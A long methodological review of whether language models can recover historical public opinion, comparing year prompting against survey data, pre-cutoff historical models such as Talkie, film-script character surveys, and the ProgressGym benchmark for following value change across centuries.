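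Accuracy varied considerably by subject and region. For changes of 0.10 or more, the models' answers moved in the right direction in 94% of pairs about the family but only around half of those about democracy, social inequality or work. In the World Values Survey data, the models got both years right in 35% of such pairs from Western countries, compared with 16% from the Middle East and North Africa and 16% from South and Southeast Asia. When opinion was stable, accuracy was about the same in Western countries and the Middle East. A question about working wives in the United States is therefore close to the best case for year prompting.

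### Whether naming the year helps

The undated answers can be used to test directly whether naming a year in the prompt works. If it does, a model's answer for 1996 should be closer to the 1996 survey than its undated answer is.

Naming the year didn't improve the models' answers on average. It improved between 20% and 44% of them, depending on the model and on whether the year was the earlier or the later one, and made a similar share worse. Saha and colleagues also used each model's undated answer for both years. When the survey results for the two years differed by less than 0.10, this got both years right more often than the dated answers did. It could not get both right when the results differed by more than 0.20, because a single answer can't be within 0.10 of both.

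The exception was naming the earlier year in pairs with the largest changes, which brought the answer closer to the survey by 0.03 to 0.05 on average in all six models. Naming the later year did very little at any size of change.

Saha and colleagues kept the combinations on which the undated answer already fitted some survey well. This leaves less room for improvement, so it probably makes the year prompt look somewhat worse than it is. They repeated the analysis for Llama with other cut-offs. The average effect of naming the earlier year was −0.013 when they kept half the combinations, −0.008 with three quarters and almost exactly zero with all of them. So for Llama, at least, a year prompt seems to be roughly useless on average rather than harmful.

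The answers also depend on the prompt's wording. When Saha and colleagues rephrased the instruction to Llama, for example by asking about 100 adults, its answers moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, twice the change they count as stable opinion. The main patterns survived because both years of a pair got the same rewording, but a researcher who compares answers from slightly different prompts could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a historical change.

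The models also had little room to reason before answering. The prompt asked for only percentages, and Saha and colleagues limited each reply to 120 tokens. A model that could first recall what happened in Bangladesh between 1996 and 2018 might do better. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on Underwood and colleagues' period questions, could reason before answering, but it is also newer than any GPT model in these tests.

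### Countries on a map of values

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) approached the same problem through a country's overall position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists built from World Values Survey answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride and obedience. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about trust, happiness, homosexuality and political participation.

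Daryani and colleagues chose 40 countries that the survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model stated a distribution ten times for each of the ten questions behind the map, and the researchers converted the averages into map positions in the same way as the survey answers. Each question came in three versions, which asked about "a population of adults", adults living in a named country, and adults living in that country in a named year.

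| Result | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the latest survey, no country or year | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Distance, country only | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Distance, country and year | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.231 |
| Movement as a share of the real change (median, ten countries) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Timing score | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
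| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map, so an error of 0.15 to 0.24 places a country in roughly the right area. Nearly all of this accuracy comes from naming the country, since adding the year changed the error by less than 0.01. This is a weak test of adding the year, though, because the year was that of the latest survey, and a model might answer for the recent past even without a year in the prompt.

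The movement figures also use earlier years and are more informative. In the surveys, ten countries, including Germany, Turkey, Brazil and Thailand, moved in a clear direction over the period. In the models' answers, they moved only 45–68% as far. Four other countries hardly changed in the surveys, but every model showed them moving further than they did. This second result is only suggestive because it rests on four countries, but it matches the false movement in ChronoCulture.

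Getting the direction right turns out to be easy on this map, because nearly all the countries drifted towards secular values and self-expression. A model could score well by pushing every country that way. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models had the timing right. They divided each country's path into steps from one survey to the next, and compared the model's steps with the real ones in the correct order and in shuffled orders:

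$$S = \operatorname{mean}_k \cos(\mathbf{m}_k, \mathbf{c}_k) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\operatorname{mean}_k \cos(\mathbf{m}_{\pi(k)}, \mathbf{c}_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the country's $k$-th step, $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the model's, and $\pi$ is a shuffled order. Suppose a country first became more secular and later moved towards self-expression. A model that makes the same two moves in the same order has an average cosine of 1, and swapping its moves lowers the average to 0. A model that moves the country equally towards secular and self-expression values at both steps has an average cosine of about 0.7 in either order, so its timing score is zero.

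Gemini's score of 0.123 was clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.203. Claude's interval began at 0.001, and those of GPT and Qwen included zero. The test is weak for a country with three surveys because there are only two steps to shuffle. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, Gemini, Claude and GPT all scored above zero. But when Daryani and colleagues left out nine countries with incomplete questions, only Gemini still scored above zero. The models' answers probably do reflect when values changed, but only slightly.

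Reversals are harder for models to reproduce because following the general drift gives the wrong answer. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe each turned back sharply at some point, which gives 24 cases across the four models. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Four cases passed: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan.

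Seven cases passed on the angle alone. For Zimbabwe, for instance, Claude turned by 150 degrees but covered only 19% of the distance. Seven is no better than chance, because a model that took its second step in a random direction would turn by at least 120 degrees a third of the time, or in eight of the 24 cases. Even the four successes may therefore be partly due to luck.

### Answers with no year in the prompt

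People rarely name a year when they ask a chatbot about public opinion, so it's worth knowing which year an undated answer resembles.

For each country, Daryani and colleagues found the survey closest to the model's undated answer and counted how many years older it was than the latest survey. Over the 36 countries that had moved, the average lag was 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. All four averages are significantly above zero, but this was almost guaranteed because a lag can't be negative. Random error in a model's answer will sometimes make an older survey the closest one, and there are no future surveys to balance this out.

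A fairer baseline is to pick one of each country's surveys at random. Judging by the survey dates, this would give an average lag of about eight years and select the latest survey for about 30% of countries. The latest survey was the closest for 36% of countries with Claude, 42% with GPT, 56% with Gemini and 58% with Qwen. On this measure, Gemini and Qwen clearly lean towards the present, while Claude is hard to distinguish from a random choice.

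Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the latest survey best matched the undated answer in 46–48% of cases, which they describe as models often resembling earlier years. For Llama, they also calculated the rates expected by chance. The latest survey was the best match 55% of the time where only two surveys existed, compared with 50% by chance, and 36% of the time where there were three or more, compared with 31% by chance. The undated answers are thus only slightly more like the latest survey than like the others, and it would be misleading to say that they belong to any particular earlier year.

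Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached what sounds like a different conclusion, that models match the most recent opinion best. They used 75 questions that the World Values Survey had repeated in its last three waves, which ran from 2005 to 2022. Their prompt named neither a country nor a year and simply asked how people might respond. They scored alignment as

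$$A = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_q\, W\big(D_{\text{model}}(q), D_{\text{country}}(q)\big)$$

which is one minus the average normalised Wasserstein distance over the questions $q$. The score was highest for the latest wave.

However, this result covers only five to eight countries for each model, mostly rich ones such as Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Liu and colleagues chose countries where the model's answers matched the latest wave about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. Most countries fell short of that standard, so the choice favours countries where the model happened to do well in that wave. The match would therefore be somewhat worse in earlier waves even if the model had no leaning towards the present. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match recent opinion because present-day people rated their answers during post-training, which is plausible,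 but they didn't test it.

The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because averaging distances and counting how many countries are closest to each survey can give different results from the same data. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, Claude's undated answers were on average 0.180 from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before. The latest survey was therefore closest on average, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. But a gap of 0.004 is so small that an earlier survey can still be closest for most countries.

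### Where the studies agree and where they can't be compared

| | Saha and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey years | 1985–2022 | About 1999–2023 | 2005–2022 |
| Countries | 72 | 40 | 5–8 per model |
| Questions | 408 | 10 | 75 |
| Named in the prompt | Country, with or without a year | Nothing, country, or country and year | Nothing |
| What they compare | All the answers to one question | A country's position on two axes | Average match over all questions |

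The two studies that named years in their prompts both found that present-day models represent a country's recent opinion fairly well, but that changing the year shifts their answers too little when opinion changed a lot. The studies used different models, questions and measures, so this finding is unlikely to be a result of one study's design.

Their figures shouldn't be compared directly, though, because distances on the map and normalised Wasserstein distances are in different units. Positions on the map can also hide changes that individual questions would reveal. If people in a country became less religious but prouder of their country, the first change would move it towards the secular end of the map and the second would move it back. But combining ten questions averages out some of the error in each, which may be why Daryani and colleagues could detect even a weak sense of timing.

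Saha and colleagues' $r$ and the 45–68% on the map both express the model's change as a share of the real change, but $r$ is a median over thousands of single questions, while the map percentages are medians over ten countries chosen for their straight paths. The higher percentages on the map are therefore not good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 handles change better than the models in ChronoCulture.

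Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may answer a year prompt poorly even if its parameters contain a record of how opinion changed, because a simple instruction may not bring that record out. In that case, a better prompt or time to reason could improve the results a good deal.

### Years before the surveys

All of these tests fall within about four decades, and most within two. Extending them to 1936 or 1850 goes well beyond the evidence, and it isn't obvious in which direction the models would be wrong.

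The changes would be much larger than most of those in ChronoCulture. American approval of working wives rose 63 points between 1936 and 1998, which is a distance of about 0.6 on a question with two options. Only 390 of ChronoCulture's 10,360 pairs reached 0.2. Naming the year in the prompt helped most with the earlier year of the largest changes, so naming 1936 might well have a stronger effect than naming 1996.

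Asking a model to answer for an earlier year might change its answers too much. People have written a great deal about how the 1930s differed from the present, and much less about how 2005 differed from 2018. A model asked about 1936 could reproduce the popular image of the period and portray people as more uniformly disapproving than they were. Underwood and colleagues noticed that GPT-6 exaggerated period manners, which is a stylistic version of the same mistake. A model that understates change over twenty years could therefore overstate it over ninety, and none of these studies could detect that.

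Early polls could fill part of the gap. Researchers could ask a model what the public thought in 1940, 1955 and 1970 and compare its answers with Gallup's results, at least for the United States and a few other countries. But the model may have been trained on those results. Gong and colleagues raise this worry even about their 2022 survey, which came out seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ends, and the famous polls of the 1930s have been in books and articles for generations. Polls whose results exist only on paper would make a better test, provided the researchers keep them offline.

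There are no comparable surveys to check answers against for years before 1935. A researcher could compare a present-day model's answer for 1900 with the output of a model trained only on text from before that year, but if the two disagreed, she couldn't use a survey to decide which was closer to public opinion. It would be even harder to date a change in attitudes, such as whether views on divorce softened in the 1850s or the 1870s, since the models struggled to place changes correctly even in the 2000s and 2010s, despite having far more text about those decades.

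## Whether the probes measure texts, people or models

When a present-day model and a pre-cutoff model give different pictures of opinion in 1900, no survey can settle which is right. A researcher can still work out where each picture might have gone wrong. Some of the people alive in 1900 wrote texts that survived, a model learned from those texts, and a probe turned the model's output into a score. An error at any of these steps ends up in the result:

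$$S - A = (T - A) + (M - T) + (S - M)$$

Here $A$ is the share of people who held an attitude, and $T$ is the share of surviving passages on the subject that express it. $M$ is how often the model would express it if it understood every question, and $S$ is the score. The equation is only arithmetic, but it shows why a match with a poll can mislead. In a 1936 Gallup poll, 18% of Americans approved of a married woman working. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of printed passages approved, that the model would approve 24% of the time, and that misunderstood questions lowered its score to 18%. The score would match the poll exactly, but only because errors of +12, −6 and −6 points cancel out.

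A value signature compares two dates, so errors that are the same at both dates cancel out. But errors often change over time, as they did in Google's book collection when the mix of books changed.

### From people to texts

Most people in the past left nothing that a model could learn from. Many couldn't write or had nobody to publish them, libraries kept only part of what printers produced, and scanning projects covered only part of what libraries kept. Historians can work around such gaps. Polay and colleagues mention research that traced enslaved people's lives through colonial ledgers, and point out that a missing record can itself be evidence. Pretraining has no equivalent, because it adjusts the model only in response to text that exists. A model asked about a group that left few texts will still answer, mostly from what other people wrote about that group.

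Outsiders can't estimate how lopsided Talkie's corpus is, because its developers have listed the kinds of text they used but, as Polay and colleagues complain, haven't released the sources. Supporters of historical models accept that historical corpora are lopsided. Göttlich and colleagues call the models condensations of "historically contingent archives" that may reproduce colonial hierarchies.

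A more varied selection of texts helps, but only partly. For the Chronologic benchmark, Underwood and colleagues added work by women, a formerly enslaved man's account of his life, and books printed in English in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. They still say that published writing mostly records elite experience. Testing a model meant to represent a random sample of people on the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which they expect would be very difficult to build.

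Texts and opinions would differ even in a society where everyone published, because authors don't write the way people answer questionnaires. Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference for American films in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, using surveys from the same years. They collected the dialogue and actions of 734 lead characters (484 men and 250 women) from the scripts of 160 films released between 1990 and 2019. The average character had 180 lines of dialogue and 133 descriptions of actions.

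A language model then wrote 15 observations about each character, five each as a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist. GPT-5-mini was given these observations and the character's name, age and period, and answered three World Values Survey questions as the character. The researchers compared these answers with those of real Americans. Higher scores mean stronger agreement that men should come first.

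| Statement | Male and female characters compared ($t$) | Characters' average minus the public's |
|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 11.17 | +1.57 |
| Men make better political leaders | 15.64 | −0.77 |
| University matters more for a boy | 14.81 | −1.21 |

Female characters disagreed more strongly than male characters with all three statements, and the gaps were wider than those between real women and men. The characters' averages also swung from decade to decade in no consistent direction, while the public's stayed fairly steady. A historian who treated films as a record of public opinion would therefore have found changes in opinion that never happened.

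The film characters were more egalitarian than the public about leadership and education but much less egalitarian about scarce jobs. Chi and colleagues attribute the wide gaps to storytelling, since the same script contains heroes who stand for values presented as admirable and villains who stand for values presented as wrong. The same is probably true of novels, which make up all of Madhusudan and colleagues' corpus and a large part of the Corpus of Historical American English.

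The study can't isolate the gap between people and texts, though, because a modern model produced the answers. The prompt never stated a character's gender, but a first name usually reveals it, and GPT-5-mini has its own learned associations with men and women. Chi and colleagues suggest rerunning the survey with only the name, age and period. If the gender gaps remained, they would come from the model, not the scripts.

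The comparison with the public also uses only six averages from each source, one for each sex in each decade. The World Values Survey has varied the number of answer options for the statement about jobs, which could account for part of the 1.57-point difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that fiction mirrors opinion, but its figures are too uncertain to use for correcting other measurements.

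### From texts to a model

A model trained on many authors learns a blend of them. If the prompt doesn't reveal who is speaking, the prediction that minimises the training penalty is a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an author from group $k$ would continue the text $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from that group. Suppose reformers wrote 30% of the passages on working wives and approved in 90% of them, while clergymen wrote the other 70% and approved in 10%. The blended model approves 34% of the time, which is neither group's view. (These numbers are invented.)

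How much this matters depends on how the researcher collects the answers. If she samples many at random, about a third will approve, so she can at least see that the texts disagree. If she takes the most probable verdict each time, her results won't show the reformers' view. She could also write the prompt in the style of a reformer's pamphlet, which would raise the reformers' weight in the formula, provided the model can recognise such a pamphlet.

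Underwood and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 uses this kind of cue. They shuffled the descriptions of context in the Chronologic questions, so that the questions came with the wrong authors, places and dates. The model's score for writing in a given voice fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its cloze score from 89.9 to 83.7. The model used the context, but it kept about four fifths of its score for voice when the context was wrong. They didn't report this test for Talkie, which is much weaker at following complicated prompts.

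The same formula applies when the groups are decades. A pre-cutoff model learns from everything written before its cutoff, which dilutes any difference between models with neighbouring cutoffs. Suppose passages from before 1913 approve of working wives 20% of the time and passages from 1913 to 1929 approve 40% of the time. If a tenth of the passages on the subject in a 1929 model's training data are from the newer period, the model will approve 22% of the time, only two points more than a 1913 model, unless the prompt makes it favour recent text.

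### Archives and minds

The linguist Thierry Poibeau raises a more basic objection in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026). He argues that literacy, genre and preservation have shaped the surviving archives, and that these models capture the structure of those archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" with textual, discursive and population-level claims.

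For working wives, a textual claim might be that the surviving books mostly condemn them. A discursive claim might be that opponents usually appealed to men's wages rather than religious duty. A population-level claim would be that most Americans disapproved. Ample evidence for the textual claim may be worthless as evidence for the population-level claim.

Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, raises a related worry about "endogenous validation", in which the procedure that makes texts scoreable also determines what counts as evidence that the scoring works. The seed-word test that Xie and colleagues ran on their moral classifier is an example, because the question and the answer came from the same word vectors. Chronologic has a milder form of the problem because it checks models of period texts against other period texts.

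The best reply is that historians have always studied things that no single mind produced. Underwood (2021) lists genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends, and argues that anyone who found meaning only in intentional communication would find little in the past. In Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen similarly describes historical models as a "simulated collectivity" rather than a person. On this view, a model that captures how a society argued about working wives is useful even if its answers don't exactly match the opinions of anyone in that society.

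The reply succeeds for claims about texts and discourse. It also fits the likelihood method that Underwood and colleagues recommend, which measures how probable a piece of advice would have been in a given kind of book and doesn't treat the model as a witness. They add that a model can be useful even if it has some modern influence. They borrow the idea of a "fusion of horizons" from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people understand the past by bringing it into contact with their own world.

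A model's 34% approval does not show what share of people approved, just as a folktale motif can reveal what a culture found frightening but not how many people were frightened. Claims about a population need evidence from outside the texts, such as polls, and are weakest for the centuries that have no such evidence.

Yakura and colleagues suggest a design that would come closer to measuring a person's mind. Researchers could train a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date, then check its predictions against what that person wrote later. Accurate predictions would show that the model had learned something lasting about that person, but only about what they were willing to write down.

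### From a model to a score

A model may have absorbed a period's attitudes perfectly and still get a misleading score because of a small change in a question's grammar. Yakura and colleagues tried two to five wordings of each moral question. One wording of the sentence about working wives made Talkie continue with a verb under every prompt they tried, so it never gave a verdict. When they told the model to avoid circular reasoning, it repeated words from the instruction in its answers, and its reasoning stayed circular.

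Failures like these are easy to spot. It is harder to notice when poor comprehension produces a sensible answer. Let $u$ be the share of prompts a model understands, $a$ its approval rate when it understands, and $g$ its approval rate when it doesn't:

$$S = u\,a + (1-u)\,g$$

In an invented example, two models both approve of working wives 50% of the time when they understand the question. When they don't, they often fall back on a stock word like "improper", so they approve only 10% of the time. If one model understands 95% of prompts and the other understands 60%, their overall approval rates are 48% and 34%. This 14-point gap comes entirely from comprehension. Pre-cutoff models are smaller and weaker than leading modern ones, so a researcher could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in values between eras.

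Kocur includes an example of model size affecting how prejudice appears. Two Polish models, trained on the same old texts, continued a phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia. The one with 107 million parameters produced a hostile stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The one with 349 million wrote like a demographic report but made up its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. A probe that counted insults would probably rate the larger model as less prejudiced, although both learned from the same corpus. This is a single sample from each model, so it shows only that such a difference can occur.

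A sensible precaution is to include questions whose answers hardly anyone in any period would dispute. If a model classifies stealing from a neighbour as wrong only 60% of the time, its answers about working wives deserve little trust.

The version of the model also matters, so Talkie should count as a different respondent after post-training. When Underwood and colleagues scored it by likelihood, post-training hardly changed its cloze accuracy but lowered its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning from 44.0% to 25.1%.

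Modern models that sort or judge the answers can add errors of their own. Johansen and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels for emotion and irony in seventeenth-century English books with labels assigned by hand. Accuracy was high in every category, but this can be misleading when a category is rare. A stricter measure, the F1 score, combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds):

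$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-5.5's F1 scores were much lower than its accuracy in every category, and irony was the worst. To see how the two scores can differ, suppose 50 of 1,000 paragraphs are ironic, and a model labels 40 as ironic but is right about only 20 of them. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as if it had labeled none as ironic, but its F1 score is 0.44. Poor detection of irony is a serious weakness for measuring values, because a satirist who mocks the opponents of working wives may repeat their arguments word for word. Johansen and colleagues also cite research in which models with over 90 or 95% precision still introduced enough bias to reverse the sign of a result.

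Even perfect comprehension and perfect judging don't guarantee that a question measures the same thing in two periods. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. It requires that people with the same attitude be equally likely to give a certain answer whatever group or period they belong to:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{attitude}, \text{period}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{attitude})$$

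The 1936 Gallup question about "the birth control movement" probably violates it. Suppose 70% of people approve of contraception both in 1936 and now, but in 1936 one approver in five dislikes the campaigners and answers no. The question then shows 56% approval in 1936 and 70% today, a rise of 14 points without any change in the attitude. (The percentages are invented.)

Yakura and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about the practice. But Gallup asked a slightly different question in 1936, so that result is a poorer benchmark for Talkie. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback for a candidate question about a 1954 Supreme Court decision, which a pre-1930 model can't know about. The rewritten question is about teaching children of different races in the same schools, so it doesn't quite match the original poll.

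### Four requirements for drawing a conclusion

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments in which people talk to a historical model. These requirements apply almost as well to value probes.

Grounding concerns which texts the model's picture of the period comes from and what those texts can represent. Boundary integrity means that nothing from after the cutoff enters through any part of the finished system, including its prompts and filters. In a specified interaction, the researchers record how they worded the questions and selected the answers, because those choices could create the contrast they report. A fair comparison varies only the date of the text, or at least measures what else differs.

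| Design | Grounding | Integrity of the boundary | Specified interaction | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Large collections, but Google's exact mix of books is unknown | Good if the dates are right, though ratings of words are modern | Good: the word list fixes the whole procedure | Weak when the mix of books changes |
| Embeddings by decade | Same collections | Good, apart from modern seed words and ratings | Good: the seed words fix the procedure | Fair with shuffled text and equal samples as controls |
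| Period-tuned models | Known novels on top of an unknown modern corpus | Poor: the modern model remains underneath | Fixed prompts, but a modern model sorts the answers | Same starting model for every decade, though it may already know some of the books |
| Pre-cutoff models | Old texts only, though not always published as a list | Best of the models that can answer questions, but with some leaks and modern post-training | Depends heavily on wording and on how researchers pick answers | Poor against a leading modern model, better against a matched one |
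| Year prompting | Unknown modern corpus, but surveys can check recent years | None | Fixed prompts, but rewording shifts the answers | Very good: only the year in the prompt changes |

No design does well on all four. Year prompting has the cleanest comparison, since the same model answers for both years, but it has no boundary to keep out later knowledge. It can place a country correctly at a recent date, which Daryani and colleagues call snapshot alignment, and still fail to reproduce how the country got there, which they call change alignment. Removing the later knowledge from a modern model wouldn't be easy because, as Underwood and colleagues point out, it would mean removing a whole social context and not just a single fact.

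The dictionary test by Fittschen and colleagues showed that pre-cutoff models have a much better boundary, but researchers have few suitable models to compare them with.

Period tuning may compare decades unfairly, even though it starts from the same model each time, because that model could already know some decades' books better than others. Madhusudan and colleagues found 59% of their 1950s novels in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models, compared with 92% of their novels from the 1990s and 2000s. A model that has already learned from the later novels might therefore learn less from fine-tuning on them. The researchers checked for this by tuning Gemini separately on novels inside and outside Books3, but they measured shared names, not attitudes.

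### Talkie and its web-trained twin

Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of twelve moral questions. The different dates of their training text may have contributed to this, but the models also differ in size, style, general ability and post-training, any of which could have played a part.

Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of Talkie with the same architecture and training computation, which rules out most explanations other than the training text for differences between the two models' answers. According to the model card for Talkie's web version, the twin was also trained on the same amount of text, 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. If Talkie's answers expressed disapproval of working wives and the twin's expressed approval, the difference would have to come from the text, because the models have the same size and architecture.

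Yakura and colleagues recommend this comparison but didn't run it. Underwood and colleagues compared Talkie with its twin on period language. Talkie was more accurate and had a better Brier score, which is the squared error of a model's probabilities (0.1574 against 0.1627, where lower is better). But predicting old prose well isn't evidence about moral attitudes.

Even the twin's training text differs from Talkie's in more than date. Talkie's corpus includes patents, case law and scientific journals, while the twin's consists of web pages, which ordinary people write far more often than they ever wrote books. A difference in attitude between the two models could therefore reflect genre or the writers' social class. Talkie's text also spans a much longer period.

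Scanning errors also make the old text harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues suspect that these errors and the mix of subjects explain why Talkie does worse than its twin on some standard tests, even though both were trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers could therefore still mistake Talkie's misunderstanding of a question for an old-fashioned opinion.

Post-training makes the two models harder to compare. The developers' release page lists base and conversational versions of talkie, but only a base version of the twin. Someone else has published a partly tuned twin, *talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)*, saved at step 1,500 of a planned 4,000, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Because its tuning is unfinished, comparing it with the conversational talkie would reintroduce a difference in training. For now, the fair test is to have both base models finish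 the same sentences.

Researchers could narrow the remaining gap by training a second twin on modern books, newspapers and legal cases, with artificial scanning errors added. If Talkie's answers still differed from that model's, the date of the text would be a much more convincing explanation. A series of models trained on similar sources with different cutoff dates would also help, although models with adjacent cutoffs would share so much text that researchers would need many samples to tell them apart.

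### Women's paid work across the designs

Women's employment is the one subject on which nearly all the designs have produced something.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Approval of a married woman working | 18% in 1936, 81% in 1998 |
| Word counts | How often authors mention a subject | No measure of approval |
| Embeddings by decade | How close occupations are to words for women | Follow women's share of each occupation, 1910–1990 |
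| Period-tuned models | Share of chief executives who are women, 1950s to 2010s | 8% to 22% in Llama, 20% to 22% in Gemini |
| Pre-cutoff model | Verdict on a wife taking a paying job | Yakura and colleagues don't print Talkie's answer |
| Year prompting | Opinions about the family, 1985–2022 | Right direction in 94% of pairs with large changes |
| Film characters | Men's right to scarce jobs, 1990–2019 | More traditional than the public, with no clear trend |

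The embeddings, the tuned Llama and year prompting all agree with the polls that acceptance grew, but they are weak confirmation because they mostly measure things other than approval. If economic need had driven women into work while approval stayed at 18%, occupations would still have moved closer to words for women in the embeddings, and later novels would still have had more women in charge of companies. A model asked about opinion in a given year might reproduce the trend because it had learned about the surveys.

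How the film characters compare with the public on women's roles depends on the question. Their answers about political leaders alone would suggest that fiction was ahead of the public, while their answers about scarce jobs alone would suggest that it was far behind. Gallup's 1936 question may have combined approval of working wives with a view about scarce jobs, so even the polls may not isolate one attitude.

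A proper test of agreement would have every kind of model that can complete sentences complete the same one about a working wife several hundred times. The models could include the base versions of Talkie and its twin, the tuned copies of Llama, and a present-day model prompted to answer for 1936 and 1969. Year prompting and period tuning both depend on modern models, so agreement between them might come from a shared source. If the base versions of Talkie and its twin also differed in the way the polls suggest, the old model's disapproval would be much less likely to come from modern knowledge of those polls.

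## Whether era probes can serve as alignment evaluations

A value probe can describe a model accurately without showing whether anything is wrong with it. Suppose a model disapproves of working wives in 80% of its completions. A historian might welcome that result in a model meant to reflect the 1920s, but it would be a serious fault in a model that gives career advice to the public.

An alignment evaluation has to distinguish these cases, so it must specify how the model ought to score. Its scores should also predict the model's behavior outside the test. Because developers use evaluations to judge their training, the scores should change when training changes the model's values.

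*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) scores models against a written constitution that describes a system of values. A researcher supplies the constitution, several models judge one another's answers against it, and the method combines these judgements into a score for each model. People can read the constitution even if they disagree with it. A probe built from dated text has only a period as its reference point, so using it as an alignment evaluation requires an argument that a model ought to resemble that period.

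### A benchmark built from nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt at such an argument in *ProgressGym*. They worry about value lock-in, in which a society's current values become so entrenched that alternatives fade. AI systems learn present-day values, including mistaken ones, and repeat them to a vast number of users. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has historically worked against lock-in, so the researchers want AI training to imitate it, a goal they call progress alignment.

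The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and tuned two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century. To teach the models to converse, they used about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged to be timeless and free of moral preferences.

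Their value probe has 5,104 questions, which they expanded from 1,868 taken from existing questionnaires and collections of dilemmas. In one, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or tell the professor about a family tragedy. The answers produce 19 scores, which together form a model's value vector:

- five for rules about harm, such as not killing and not depriving people of freedom
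- five for rules of social conduct, such as not deceiving and not breaking promises
- five for the moral foundations
- four for traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews

### Following, predicting and influencing values

In the task called PG-Follow, an AI model moves through the centuries in order. At each step it trains on answers from that century's model, and the benchmark compares the two value vectors:

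$$U = \sum_n \cos\big(\phi(\hat{s}_n),\, \phi(\theta_n)\big)$$

Here $\hat{s}_n$ is the century model at step $n$, $\theta_n$ is the AI model after training, and $\phi$ maps either model to its value vector. A perfect follower would score 8.

Suppose there are only two centuries and two values, obedience and care. In this invented example, the earlier century's vector is (0.9, 0.6) and the later one's is (0.6, 0.9), so the two values have swapped places. An AI that matches both centuries scores 1 + 1 = 2. An AI that repeats the earlier century's vector for both scores 1 + 0.92 = 1.92. It misses the reversal but still gets 96% of the maximum score, because vectors made of positive numbers tend to point in similar directions.

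PG-Predict gives the AI the same information but awards more credit for resembling later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the human population. A model representing that population learns partly from the next century's model and partly from the AI's answers, and the score depends on how closely the population comes to resemble later centuries. An AI that kept repeating old values would slow the population's change and lower the score. Both tasks have a maximum score of 45.

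### The baseline results

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of training. "Lifelong" methods train the AI on the current century's answers, while "extrapolative" methods train it on a forecast. They record each preference between two answers as −1 or +1. If a preference goes from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, extending the straight line gives +3 for the century after that, and the AI is trained on that example three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

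They combined each method with two standard ways of training an AI on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict preferences, then rewards the AI for outputs that model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the AI directly on the preferences, without a separate model.

| Training target | Starts each century from | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
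|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answers | Previous result | 3.579 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 |
| Current answers | Original model | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 |
| Straight-line forecast | Previous result | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 |
| Straight-line forecast | Original model | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 |
| Curved forecast | Previous result | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 |
| Curved forecast | Original model | 6.753 | 6.624 | 29.489 | 29.807 |

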